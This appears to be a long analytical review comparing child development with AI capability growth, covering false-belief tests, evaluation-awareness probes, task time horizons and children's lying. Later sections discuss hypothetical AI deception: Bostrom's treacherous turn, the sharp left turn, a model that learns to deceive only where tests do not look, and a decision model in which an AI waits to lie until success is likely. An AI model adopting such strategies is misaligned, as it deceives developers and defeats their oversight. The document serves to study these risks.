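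GPT-4o, an older model, assigned only 43% probability to the right container when it wasn't told where the object had gone, and about 77% when it was. The curse of knowledge would produce the opposite pattern. Its answers also fell into two groups, so it may seldom have given an answer near these averages. GPT-4o answered each question several times, so the two groups may reflect a single model switching between two ways of answering. Monthly tests can't easily show such switching in a child.

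*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* uses a harder kind of test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model has to plan and carry out actions that give someone else a particular belief, which is closer to what a deceptive system would need to do. The statistics it reports imply these success rates on the false-belief tasks:

| Who took the test | Success rate |
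|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| People | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 80% |

The small, older models failed almost completely, but the table doesn't establish that the improvement was abrupt. A plan can fail at any step, so pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, as it does with 40-digit sums. The models also come from three companies and differ in size, data and training method. Scoring each move across several sizes of the same model would be much more informative.

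### Hard tasks before easy ones

Children usually understand that people have different tastes before they understand that people can hide their emotions. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked for the same order in language models. For *CogToM*, they turned 46 psychological tests into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English and gave them to 22 models.

The models often reversed the order in which children master these tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether the model understands that someone who has seen a thing knows about it. Children usually master this early. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 71% on hidden emotions but 5% on the earliest task, about other people's tastes. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score of 5% suggests that the model followed a wrong rule, like a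 three-year-old who always points at the object's real location.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 230 models that can process images as well as text. The models did worse on abilities that Piaget's theory places in early childhood, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, than on abilities it places later. Increasing model size also improved the early abilities less than the later ones. Performance on the later abilities didn't correlate with performance on the early ones that are supposed to support them, which counts against the idea that models must develop abilities in the same order as children.

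Both teams see this as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are very easy for people are hard for machines. Writers often describe people hiding their feelings, but they don't need to state that a person who looks in a drawer knows what is in it.

The reversal is less clear because a task can change when researchers put it into words. A toddler sees another person look into a box, while a model reads a description with four similar answers. The difficulty of the text version may be only weakly related to the difficulty of the original. Li and colleagues' order is also debatable. They place understanding what others want in Piaget's last stage, which begins in adolescence, but most three-year-olds can predict that another person will choose a food that they, the children, dislike.

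Another problem with GPT-5.1's scores is that Tong and colleagues used the model to write most of the questions. When its answers disagreed with those of human experts, the researchers revised or dropped the question. This should have raised its scores, so the 62% is surprisingly low. One possible reason is that the models had to answer immediately with a letter. GPT-5.1 may be able to apply the rule that seeing leads to knowing, but make mistakes when it can't work through the question first, which would make this a problem of performance rather than competence.

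Average scores in *CogToM* rose from around 50% for models released in 2023 to over 80% for the best models of late 2025. These scores average 46 tasks, so they are weak evidence of how any one ability grew.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is the part of situational awareness that matters most for safety tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this awareness inside 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion weights. The method needs no answer from the model. Researchers give it prompts that suggest either a test or ordinary use, and record the activations in each layer. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, called a probe. They then score 400 new prompts by how far each prompt's activations point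 in that direction.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC. If you pick one test prompt and one ordinary prompt at random, the AUROC is the chance that the test prompt gets the higher score. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. The study reports that the distance from 0.5 grows with the size of the model as a power law:

|AUROC − 0.5| = *c* × *N*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of weights and *c* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in size then multiplies the distance by the same amount. If this were right, developers could predict how aware the next model would be, and nothing would arrive suddenly.

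I doubt that the evidence is strong enough for such predictions. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so the law has to fail at some size. If the distance were 0.1 at a billion weights and grew by half with every tenfold increase in weights, it would pass 0.5 at 10 trillion. The analysis also used the best layer in each model, which slightly favours large models because they have more layers to choose from. It counted a probe as a sign of awareness even if it got the two kinds of prompt the wrong way round. It also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, for the stated reason that they may have seen test questions during training.

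*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the power law on 11 models from three families, including Qwen, and didn't find it. In two of the families, the evaluation-awareness signal either went up and down with size or was weaker in larger models. The layer where it was strongest also shifted from late in small models to early in large ones. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explained these patterns.

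A probe also can't show whether a model uses the information. Test questions tend to be written differently from everyday requests, and a probe might pick up only the style. The 2026 study found that what the probes detected didn't always match how the models behaved, and that the relationship differed between model families. Infants who look at the right place but can't answer the question present the same problem. A model might be able to recognise a test long before this ability affects its behaviour, which could then change quickly.

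Some researchers have tried to test introspection, a model's knowledge of its own internal states, with a method a little like the mark test. They change something inside the model, for instance by adding a direction like the one for "thinks", and see whether the model can detect the change. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite several 2026 studies suggesting that models sometimes can, though only some researchers call this introspection. As with the mark test, success would show that the model can detect one kind of change, not that it has a general idea of itself.

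Neither the probes nor these experiments can yet show whether the change is abrupt or gradual. The two probe studies compare finished models of different sizes, and their results conflict on whether there is a trend. Researchers would need to follow one model through its training and measure both the internal signal and the behaviour. If the signal grew steadily while the behaviour changed all at once, developers would have an early warning.

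### From minutes to hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over a range of tasks, most of them in software, and lets models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success roughly follows

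*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

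METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models' horizons may be slightly or far above that. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can be trusted with two days' work.

Of the three abilities, finishing long tasks shows the clearest gradual growth across releases. With *b* set to 1, on a task that takes a person eight hours, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 11% of the time, one with an eight-hour horizon 50%, and one with a 64-hour horizon 89%. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes two years to grow from one hour to 64, with several models released along the way. But the chart has only one point per model, so it can't show whether the ability grows evenly during a training run.

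A long horizon also differs from episodic foresight. In the spoon test, the child has to notice a future need by herself and prepare for it when nothing around her prompts her to. In METR's tasks, the model is given a goal at the start, and the need is present throughout. METR also measures task length by how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner. Developers often train models with rewards on similar tasks, so success may come from learned habits, much as apes may choose a tool because it got them grapes before.

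A fairer test would copy the two-room setup. An AI agent could come across a locked file during one job, then move on to an unrelated job where it finds several passwords and can save only one. Nobody would mention the file or tell the agent that it will return to it. Researchers could give each agent a single trial with a new problem, and repeat this with many problems and checkpoints, to see whether foresight in Tulving's sense grows along with the time horizon or separately from it.

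## How does training a model differ from a child growing up?

Most hearing children begin to pass false-belief tasks at around four, but age itself doesn't cause the change. Between three and four, a child's brain matures, her self-control improves, and she hears another year of talk about what people think and want. A language model has no brain that matures by itself, but it is trained on far more language than any child hears. How well child development can guide expectations about models therefore depends partly on what causes the change in children.

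### Brain growth and self-control

In *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind*, Grosse Wiesmann, Schreiber and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 17 children aged 3 to 3½ and 26 aged 4 to 4½. They measured how directly water moves along the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, because this increases as the fibres mature. The younger children averaged 8% on false-belief questions and the older ones 65%. Children with higher scores tended to have more mature white matter near regions that adults use to think about beliefs. Age-related changes in white matter accounted for 4% to 10% of the variation in scores, even after the researchers controlled for language, executive function and the other effects of age.

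This weakly supports the idea that children can't understand false beliefs until their brains have matured enough. The researchers scanned each child only once, so they couldn't tell whether mature fibres led to better scores or whether practice in thinking about minds changed the fibres. They also tested no children between three and a half and four, so the large difference between the groups doesn't show that any child changed quickly.

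*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. It found a moderate link between false-belief understanding and executive function, which includes self-control, and the link was similar across cultures. Children may need self-control to pass false-belief tests, or to learn about minds in the first place. Most of the evidence suggests that executive function comes first, although some studies that followed children over time found that early theory of mind also predicted later executive function.

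### Deaf children and late language

Deaf children provide some of the best evidence about experience. Between 5% and 10% of them have deaf parents who sign, so they see fluent conversation from birth. Most of the others have hearing parents who can't sign, and may have little conversation with anyone for years. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe a study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal that compared these groups on three false-belief tasks:

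| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, using speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Deaf, from hearing families, late to learn signing | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers passed 48% of the tasks, about what Wellman and colleagues' curve predicts for hearing children of three and a half. The deaf children with a signer at home did as well as the hearing preschoolers, so deafness alone can't explain the late signers' score. The three groups with hearing loss also had similar non-verbal intelligence, and their teachers rated their language about equally.

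The late signers might have understood false beliefs but not the questions. Woolfe, Want and Siegal reduced this problem in *Signposts to Development* by using pictures of thoughts. Late signers still did worse, even when the researchers took grammar, spatial ability and executive function into account. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" predicted their scores even on tasks that needed very few words. Language therefore seems to help children learn to reason about false beliefs, as well as understand the test.

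Experience still matters well after the preschool years. In Estonia, children of about 12 who had signed from birth did as well as hearing children if their school used sign language, but worse if it taught mainly through speech. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that deaf children of hearing parents often reach the milestones only in adolescence, though the delay is shrinking as more of them get cochlear implants early.

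In Nicaragua, deaf people had no shared sign language until schools brought them together in the 1970s. The first pupils invented a simple one, which later pupils developed into a full language. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether eight signers from the first group and ten from a later one understood that someone can hold a false belief. They ran the tests in 2001 and again in 2003. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that at first only people who used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", passed, and all of them came from the later group. By the second visit, many of the older signers had learned such signs from the younger ones and now passed too.

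These adults had mature brains long before they passed, so a mature brain isn't enough to pass. But two visits two years apart can't show whether they changed abruptly. Tager-Flusberg also expects they understood something about beliefs before they could pass, which a test of where they looked might have revealed.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who had never learned a conventional language. Each chose the best of three plates of biscuits, then discovered that the four biscuits on the fullest plate were fake. They then earned money if they correctly predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. All four wrongly predicted that the newcomer would avoid the fake biscuits. They had no trouble with an easier task about what someone else could see.

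Four people are too few for much confidence, since all four would fail about 6% of the time even if each had a 50% chance of predicting correctly. Only four of eight hearing adults with little schooling passed the biscuit task, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. Perhaps schooling matters as well as language, or the task is harder than it looks.

### How far does age set the timing?

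Training can also improve children's theory of mind. Hofmann, Doan and colleagues (2016), in *Training Children's Theory-of-Mind*, combined 45 controlled studies of 1,529 children. Training raised scores by an average of 0.75 standard deviations compared with control activities. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained child did better than about 77% of the untrained ones. Longer sessions had larger effects. Ordinary family life seems to matter less. In *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, Devine and Hughes combined 93 studies and found that false belief understanding was only modestly linked to social class, number of siblings and parents' talk about mental states.

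The children in the training studies were just over five on average, so these results don't show how early a child could pass with enough help. Some children may also be readier to learn than others. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) cites a 2013 study in which preschoolers' executive function predicted how much they improved with training.

Brain growth probably limits how early children can pass, while language and conversation strongly affect how much later they do. The evidence for the effect of language and conversation is much better than the evidence for a limit set by brain growth. Age predicts success well among hearing children partly because most of them have heard a lot of conversation by age four. Results from the Nicaraguan adults also suggest that someone who has lacked only one ingredient for decades can catch up within two years of getting it.

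### Text by adults and no biological timetable

A child hears people talk about minds a little at a time, often as they discuss something happening in front of her. A model's pretraining text, which includes novels and psychology textbooks, comes in random order and was written by people who already understand false beliefs, know who they are and plan ahead.

Change is more likely to be gradual if models learn from examples one kind at a time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research suggesting that models generalise mainly by similarity to examples they have seen. When a model had to turn the invented adjective "friquish" into a noun, the word's similarity to words such as "selfish" explained the answer better than a grammar rule did. Such a model might first handle false-belief stories that resemble its training text, then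 slowly extend to less familiar ones.

But learning from adults may also remove some of the early signs. *CogToM* shows that models don't have to make children's mistakes in the order children do, so developers who wait for childlike errors as a warning may never see them.

Models also have no shared biological timetable. Most children's brains mature at similar rates, and parents can't speed this up tenfold. A model's progress depends on how much text and computing power its developers use. Models therefore lack one possible cause of jumps in children, a brain mechanism that starts working at a certain age. They also lack a biological limit on speed, so they could change much faster than children in calendar time, even if the change is just as smooth.

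### Larger steps and new individuals

A child's brain grows gradually, but a developer's next model may be ten times larger than the last. This makes abrupt change between models much more likely. Suppose the odds of passing a test rise in proportion to a model's size, and the current model passes 20% of the time. A model 10% larger would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times larger about 71%. Ability rises smoothly with size in this example, but the results jump because nobody has built the models in between. Developers often change the data and training methods at the same time, which can make the jump larger.

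A child who fails a false-belief task at three and passes it at five is the same person throughout. A new model often starts from new random weights, so it is a new individual. A chart of releases is then like a comparison between one three-year-old and a different child aged five.

As with the addition networks, chance can make the difference between two individuals look like a jump, and it can do so even when scores don't form two clusters. Suppose models of an old design average 50% on a test, models of a new design average 60%, and each design's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer trains one model of each design, the new model will score lower than the old one 24% of the time. Another 24% of the time, it will lead by more than 20 points, twice the average difference between the designs.

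Corrections don't automatically carry over to a new individual either. If developers train one model to stop misleading people, they change only that model's weights, and the problem can return in the next model unless they train it the same way. But some new versions continue an existing model's training, so they are closer to a child who has grown older.

### New tools and familiar tests

Even after training ends, a better prompt can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. Similarly, more toddlers passed the mark test when researchers first asked them to wipe a doll's nose. Developers can also give a finished model tools, such as a place to save notes. If a model fails at long jobs only because it loses track of what it has done, it might improve greatly the day it can save notes.

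Connecting a model to a new tool makes abrupt change more likely, because what people can do with the model changes while its weights stay the same. The closest human parallel may be the Nicaraguan signers, who needed signs for mental states before they could pass false-belief tests. But they took months or years to learn those signs, while a developer can connect a tool to every copy of a model at once.

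Models may also train on the tests that researchers later use to judge them. A model may have met the questions in its pretraining text, or its developers may have trained it on similar ones. Suppose that a model can answer 30% of a certain kind of question and then memorises the answers to half the questions in one test. Its score will rise to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%

although it would still get only 30% of new questions right. The score has jumped, but the ability hasn't changed.

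Training on safety tests can have the opposite effect and hide a change. A model might learn not to deceive people in the situations that developers test, but still deceive them elsewhere. If it slowly got better at deception, the tests would not detect the improvement, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly when someone discovered it in ordinary use.

### How releases turn a slope into steps

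Suppose that a company's best internal model improves smoothly, with a pass rate that follows the logistic curve. If *k* is 0.4 per month, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 11 months. The company reaches 50% in month 12 and releases its current model every six months:

| Month of release | Pass rate | Rise since the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 6 | 8% | 7 points |
| 12 | 50% | 42 points |
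| 18 | 92% | 42 points |
| 24 | 99% | 7 points |

The public would see two large jumps, but someone who tested the internal model every month would never see its score rise by more than 10 points between tests. If the company released models only in months 6 and 18, the public would see one jump, from 8% to 92%.

For tests *d* months apart, the largest possible rise between two tests is

(e^(*kd*/2) − 1) / (e^(*kd*/2) + 1)

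To keep every rise below 20 points, *d* has to be less than about 0.8/*k*, or a little under a fifth of the time the climb takes. An 11-month climb requires a test every two months, and a five-week climb one about every six days. A chart of releases can't rule out a real jump either, because a jump between two releases would produce the same chart.

### Gradual change can be fast

Change is gradual if it passes through intermediate levels, however quickly it does so. Suppose a model's ability climbs steadily while it trains on 300 billion tokens, at 40 billion tokens a day. The climb takes seven and a half days. With enough hardware to train ten times as fast, it would take 18 hours, but a chart of ability against tokens would look the same.

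When a child wavers for a year before settling into a new ability, her parents have that year to notice. If a model's ability rises smoothly over one week of training and developers need three weeks to investigate a warning sign, the rise will end before they finish unless they pause the training. Saving more checkpoints would give them a more detailed record of the rise but no extra time to respond.

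Growth across releases can also be both smooth and fast, as METR's time horizons suggest.

### What still applies to models

Many lessons from studying children still apply to models despite these differences, because they concern measurement rather than biology. In both, averages can hide jumps, abilities appearing in a fixed order doesn't show that development happens in stages, and a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

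Findings that depend on how children in particular develop don't carry over to models. These include the age at which children pass a task, the order in which they master tasks, and how many of them change suddenly. Even if Baker and colleagues had found that every child changed overnight, developers couldn't conclude that a model would.

Researchers can run controlled experiments on models that they can't run on children. Psychologists can't deprive a child of language to see whether she would still understand false beliefs, so they study people who already lacked it, such as some deaf children. Researchers could train two small models that start from the same weights and differ only in whether their training text includes words such as "think" and "know". If only one learned to track beliefs, this would be better evidence of what caused the difference than any comparison of deaf and hearing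 children, but it would apply only to models.

### The case for a closer parallel

Kendiukhov's review describes several ways in which training a model resembles childhood. In one study, models first produced something like babbling, then learned grammar, and then meaning. Other researchers compared models with recordings of brain activity. Early in training, the models represented features of language that children's brains also represent, and later they represented features found only in adults. Models also seem to learn new abilities less easily late in training, much as people find it harder to learn a language later in life.

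The review also includes a good candidate for a jump. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and her colleagues studied 34 transformers. All those with more than one layer abruptly learned to use patterns earlier in a text to predict what comes next, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, earlier text improved their predictions by less than 0.15 nats, which typically multiplies the probability of the right word by less than 1.16. Afterwards, the improvement was about 0.4 nats, which typically multiplies it by about 1.5.

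Nine-year-old deaf children who learned to sign late can do worse at reasoning about beliefs than hearing four-year-olds, so experience with language may predict this ability better than age does. Similarly, Kendiukhov describes research in which a model's loss on ordinary text predicted its abilities better than its size did. A model performed at chance on a difficult task until its loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. Perhaps children and models both have to learn enough language before they can reason about beliefs.

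However, similar stages can have different causes. Language itself may force any learner to pick up simple patterns before complex ones, as Kendiukhov also suggests. Most of the parallels concern language, and they provide little evidence about whether self-knowledge or planning develops in a similar way. The change that Olsson and her colleagues found was complete after about a thousandth as much text as was used to train OLMo 2, whose belief reasoning improved much later. A threshold in the loss also does not imply a jump, since a model may improve steadily after passing it.

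## Would weak and visible forms of a dangerous ability come first?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that the first system capable of seriously deceiving its developers will get away with it. Others expect many systems to deceive badly before one does it well. Some of them have compared AI with a growing child, and children's lying is a good test of which expectation is more plausible.

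### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, the philosopher imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. The systems make fewer mistakes as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in an isolated environment, where its behaviour also improves as it gets smarter, and they let it out, with disastrous results.

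In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. People in his story see early failures, but these come from poor judgement rather than deception, so people don't learn from fixing them how to catch a system that hides its goals.

Some versions would be even harder to catch. An AI that expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals might accept being shut down. It could malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who investigate, so that they trust the next system more.

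In another version, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to please the project's sponsor, which it can only do by being helpful. Then it becomes smart enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its behaviour changes abruptly, even if its intelligence grew smoothly, and there was no earlier deception to detect.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start to work well far outside the situations they trained in, but that their good behaviour won't carry over. He calls this a sharp left turn. It can happen without any earlier deception, since a system might really accept being shut down until it reasons well enough to work out that shutdown would keep it from its goals. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* describes how an AI could take a sharp left turn when it becomes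 more general, which could lead to a treacherous turn later, when it is strong enough to take over.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex because these led to more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting the goal of having as many descendants as possible. He also points out how sharply humans with machines overtook other animals in speed and carrying capacity.

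The analogy is better evidence that goals can diverge than that they do so suddenly. People with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without aircraft, so culture may explain a lot of the later acceleration, as some of Soares's critics argue. Natural selection also couldn't foresee a problem and change course. Soares accepts that human developers can do this, but he doesn't think current proposals use this advantage enough.

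He expects little further warning because he thinks most of the relevant evidence is already available. He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may not be persuaded until it is too late. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humanity gets only one real attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. On this view, success with weaker systems is little preparation. A page on the book's website, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, discusses evidence that training a language model to behave well in one respect can improve its behaviour in others. It describes this as a good sign for weak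 AI, but says the model probably hasn't learned real goodness and that a superintelligence pursuing whatever the model did learn would likely produce bad results.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite claim, that good behaviour carries over to new situations better than abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI.

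Others expect gradual change, a view the researcher Paul Christiano is well known for defending. They argue that before anyone has an AI that could overpower everyone else, other people will have slightly weaker ones and can use them to keep it in check. But even if there are many intermediate systems, they may not show what is wrong with their successors.

### The sordid stumble

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that a treacherous turn is possible but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting on weaker AIs to find out when they turn on their creators.

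In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel argues that a system with limited resources can more easily acquire human values than fake them, because those values are complicated. He says a system that fakes them has to work out how a sincere person would behave while secretly pursuing something else, and its lies soon become hard to keep consistent.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, turned this into a prediction they call the sordid stumble, which is that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can convince people that its values are good. They add that detection also depends on people's efforts, since even clumsy deception can succeed if nobody is looking for it.

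Goertzel's argument holds only if people teach the AI human values consistently in real situations and the AI has little computing power beyond what its tasks require. An AI with plenty of spare computing power could use it to pretend to hold those values.

The argument also leaves out a third possibility, that before a sharp left turn an AI might neither share human values nor fake them, and so would have no lies to maintain.

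Stuart Armstrong and a co-author describe an AI that chooses news stories and gets a reward when readers label them unbiased. By trial and error, it might discover that one blatantly biased story makes the other twenty seem fair. Its skill at manipulating readers could grow gradually, without it telling a lie that someone could catch. The early manipulation would look like success at choosing unbiased stories. Developers could still notice it if they judged the stories themselves instead of relying on readers' labels.

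### Raising an AI like a child

Goertzel applies his argument to children as well as AI, and he has described his own AI project's progress in stages much like Piaget's. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommend teaching ethics to an AI in a way that fits its stage of development. This would help only if its abilities developed in a predictable order. Language models often master tasks in a different order from children, so a syllabus designed for children might not suit them.

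In 2019 Michaël Trazzi compared deception in children and early AI. A learner first discovers that someone is supervising it, then realises that it would prefer not to be watched. Parents have a gap in which they can notice and correct a child's values. Trazzi thought that Bostrom and Goertzel really disagree about how long these steps would last in an AI, and how obvious its bad values would be in the meantime. One reader objected that a child who is corrected for lying may just learn better tactics.

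### How children learn to lie

Psychologists study lying in children by tempting a child to peek at something while an adult isn't looking. A hidden camera records what the child does, and the adult then asks whether the child peeked.

Angela Evans and Kang Lee (2013) asked 65 two- and three-year-olds to identify toys from sounds. The last sound had nothing to do with the toy, so a child could name the toy only by peeking. In another experiment, Victoria Talwar, Heidi Gordon and Lee left 116 older children alone with a quiz card that had the answer on the back.

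| | Ages 2 and 3 | Ages 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Peeked | 80% | 50% |
| Denied it, among those who peeked | 40% | 93% |
| Then gave the right answer, among those who denied it | 76% | 50% |

Only a quarter of the two-year-olds lied, compared with most of the three-year-olds. Children with better executive function lied more. Yet most of those who lied went on to name the toy, apparently without realising that this gave them away.

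In a later study, Talwar and Lee found that children's first denials were related to their understanding of false beliefs. The children's ability to keep their story consistent was related to their understanding of beliefs about beliefs. But some children lie at two, well before most can pass a spoken false-belief task. They may have learned only that saying "no" keeps them out of trouble, without meaning to make anyone believe something false. If so, these first lies aren't simply a weaker form of later deception.

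Many of the older children who lied about looking also revealed that they had looked. The back of the quiz card had a picture of an animal, and 56% of the liars could name it, compared with 17.6% of the other children. After the same correction for guessing as in the foresight tests, the share of liars who revealed it was about 47%.

Clumsy lying therefore seems to last for years. This partly supports Goertzel's expectation, because it shows that a learner can start to deceive people long before becoming good at it. But it doesn't show that children improve gradually, since each child took one test and the two age groups did different tasks.

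The experiments also show that many early lies aren't visible. The researchers used a camera to identify who had lied. If they had relied on the follow-up question alone, they would have missed about a quarter of the youngest liars and half of the older ones. The older liars' facial expressions didn't reveal the lies either, until the children had to explain how they knew the answer.

### When is a bad lie worth the risk?

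Whether a bad liar lies at all depends partly on what it has to lose. Let *W* be the value of a successful lie to the liar, *F* the value of a failed one, and *H* the value of telling the truth. If nothing else matters, it should lie when its chance of success is greater than

(*H* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

A child who has already peeked will probably get into trouble if she confesses, and into only slightly more trouble if she lies and gets caught. If a successful lie is worth 10 to her (*W*), honesty 2 (*H*) and a failed lie 1 (*F*), she does better on average by lying whenever her chance of success is above 11%. This would be true even if most of her lies failed, and adults would catch many of them.

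For an AI that can do well by cooperating but expects developers to shut it down if they catch it lying, *H* might be 9 and *F* 0, so it should wait until its chance of success is above 90%. Its ability to deceive might grow very gradually, but developers would see no unconvincing lies along the way. In this example, Goertzel's prediction fits the child and Bostrom's fits the AI.

Another experiment suggests that children lie less when a lie could get them blamed. Talwar and other colleagues had parents pretend to break a puppet and ask their child to keep it secret. When an experimenter asked whether the parent had broken it, between 20% and 33% of children who had been in the room lied. Among children who had been elsewhere, and so couldn't be blamed, 49% lied. The children were presumably about equally able to lie, so when a learner doesn't lie, it may only be because it has little reason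 to.

A bad liar is probably also bad at judging its own lies, which is the best reason to expect visible failures even from a cautious AI. Lying well and judging a lie both require predicting what people will notice. An AI that overestimated its chances would lie too early and get caught. But caution may be easier to learn than skill. A language model's training text contains many stories of liars who get caught, so it could learn that lying is risky before it could lie well.

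### Adults know more than children

Parents catch many of their children's lies because they already know the truth. They were also once children, and they are better at deception than a three-year-old. Developers may not have these advantages over an AI, especially if it writes more code than they can check or does research they don't fully understand.

Suppose a learner tells *n* clumsy lies before it becomes good at lying, and each has an independent chance *c* of detection. The chance that someone catches at least one is

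1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With 30 early lies and a 10% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 96%. If the chance of catching each lie falls to 1%, the chance of catching at least one is only 26%. If the learner doesn't lie until it is good at lying, *n* is zero and there are no early lies to catch.

People detected several unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, so some failures are visible, but we can't tell from these cases how many others went unseen. Two independent checks would give a rough estimate. If one check finds 20 cases, another finds 15, and 10 cases appear in both, there are probably about 30 in total, including five that both checks missed. This is an underestimate if the cases one check misses are also harder for the other to find, as they probably would be if an AI were hiding them.

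Developers could also waste the warnings they get. Suppose that 20 of 100 models deceive people and a test catches 16 of them. The developers retrain those 16 until they pass, but four of them have only learned to deceive people in ways the test misses. Including the four that the test missed originally, eight models still deceive people, and the test catches none of them.
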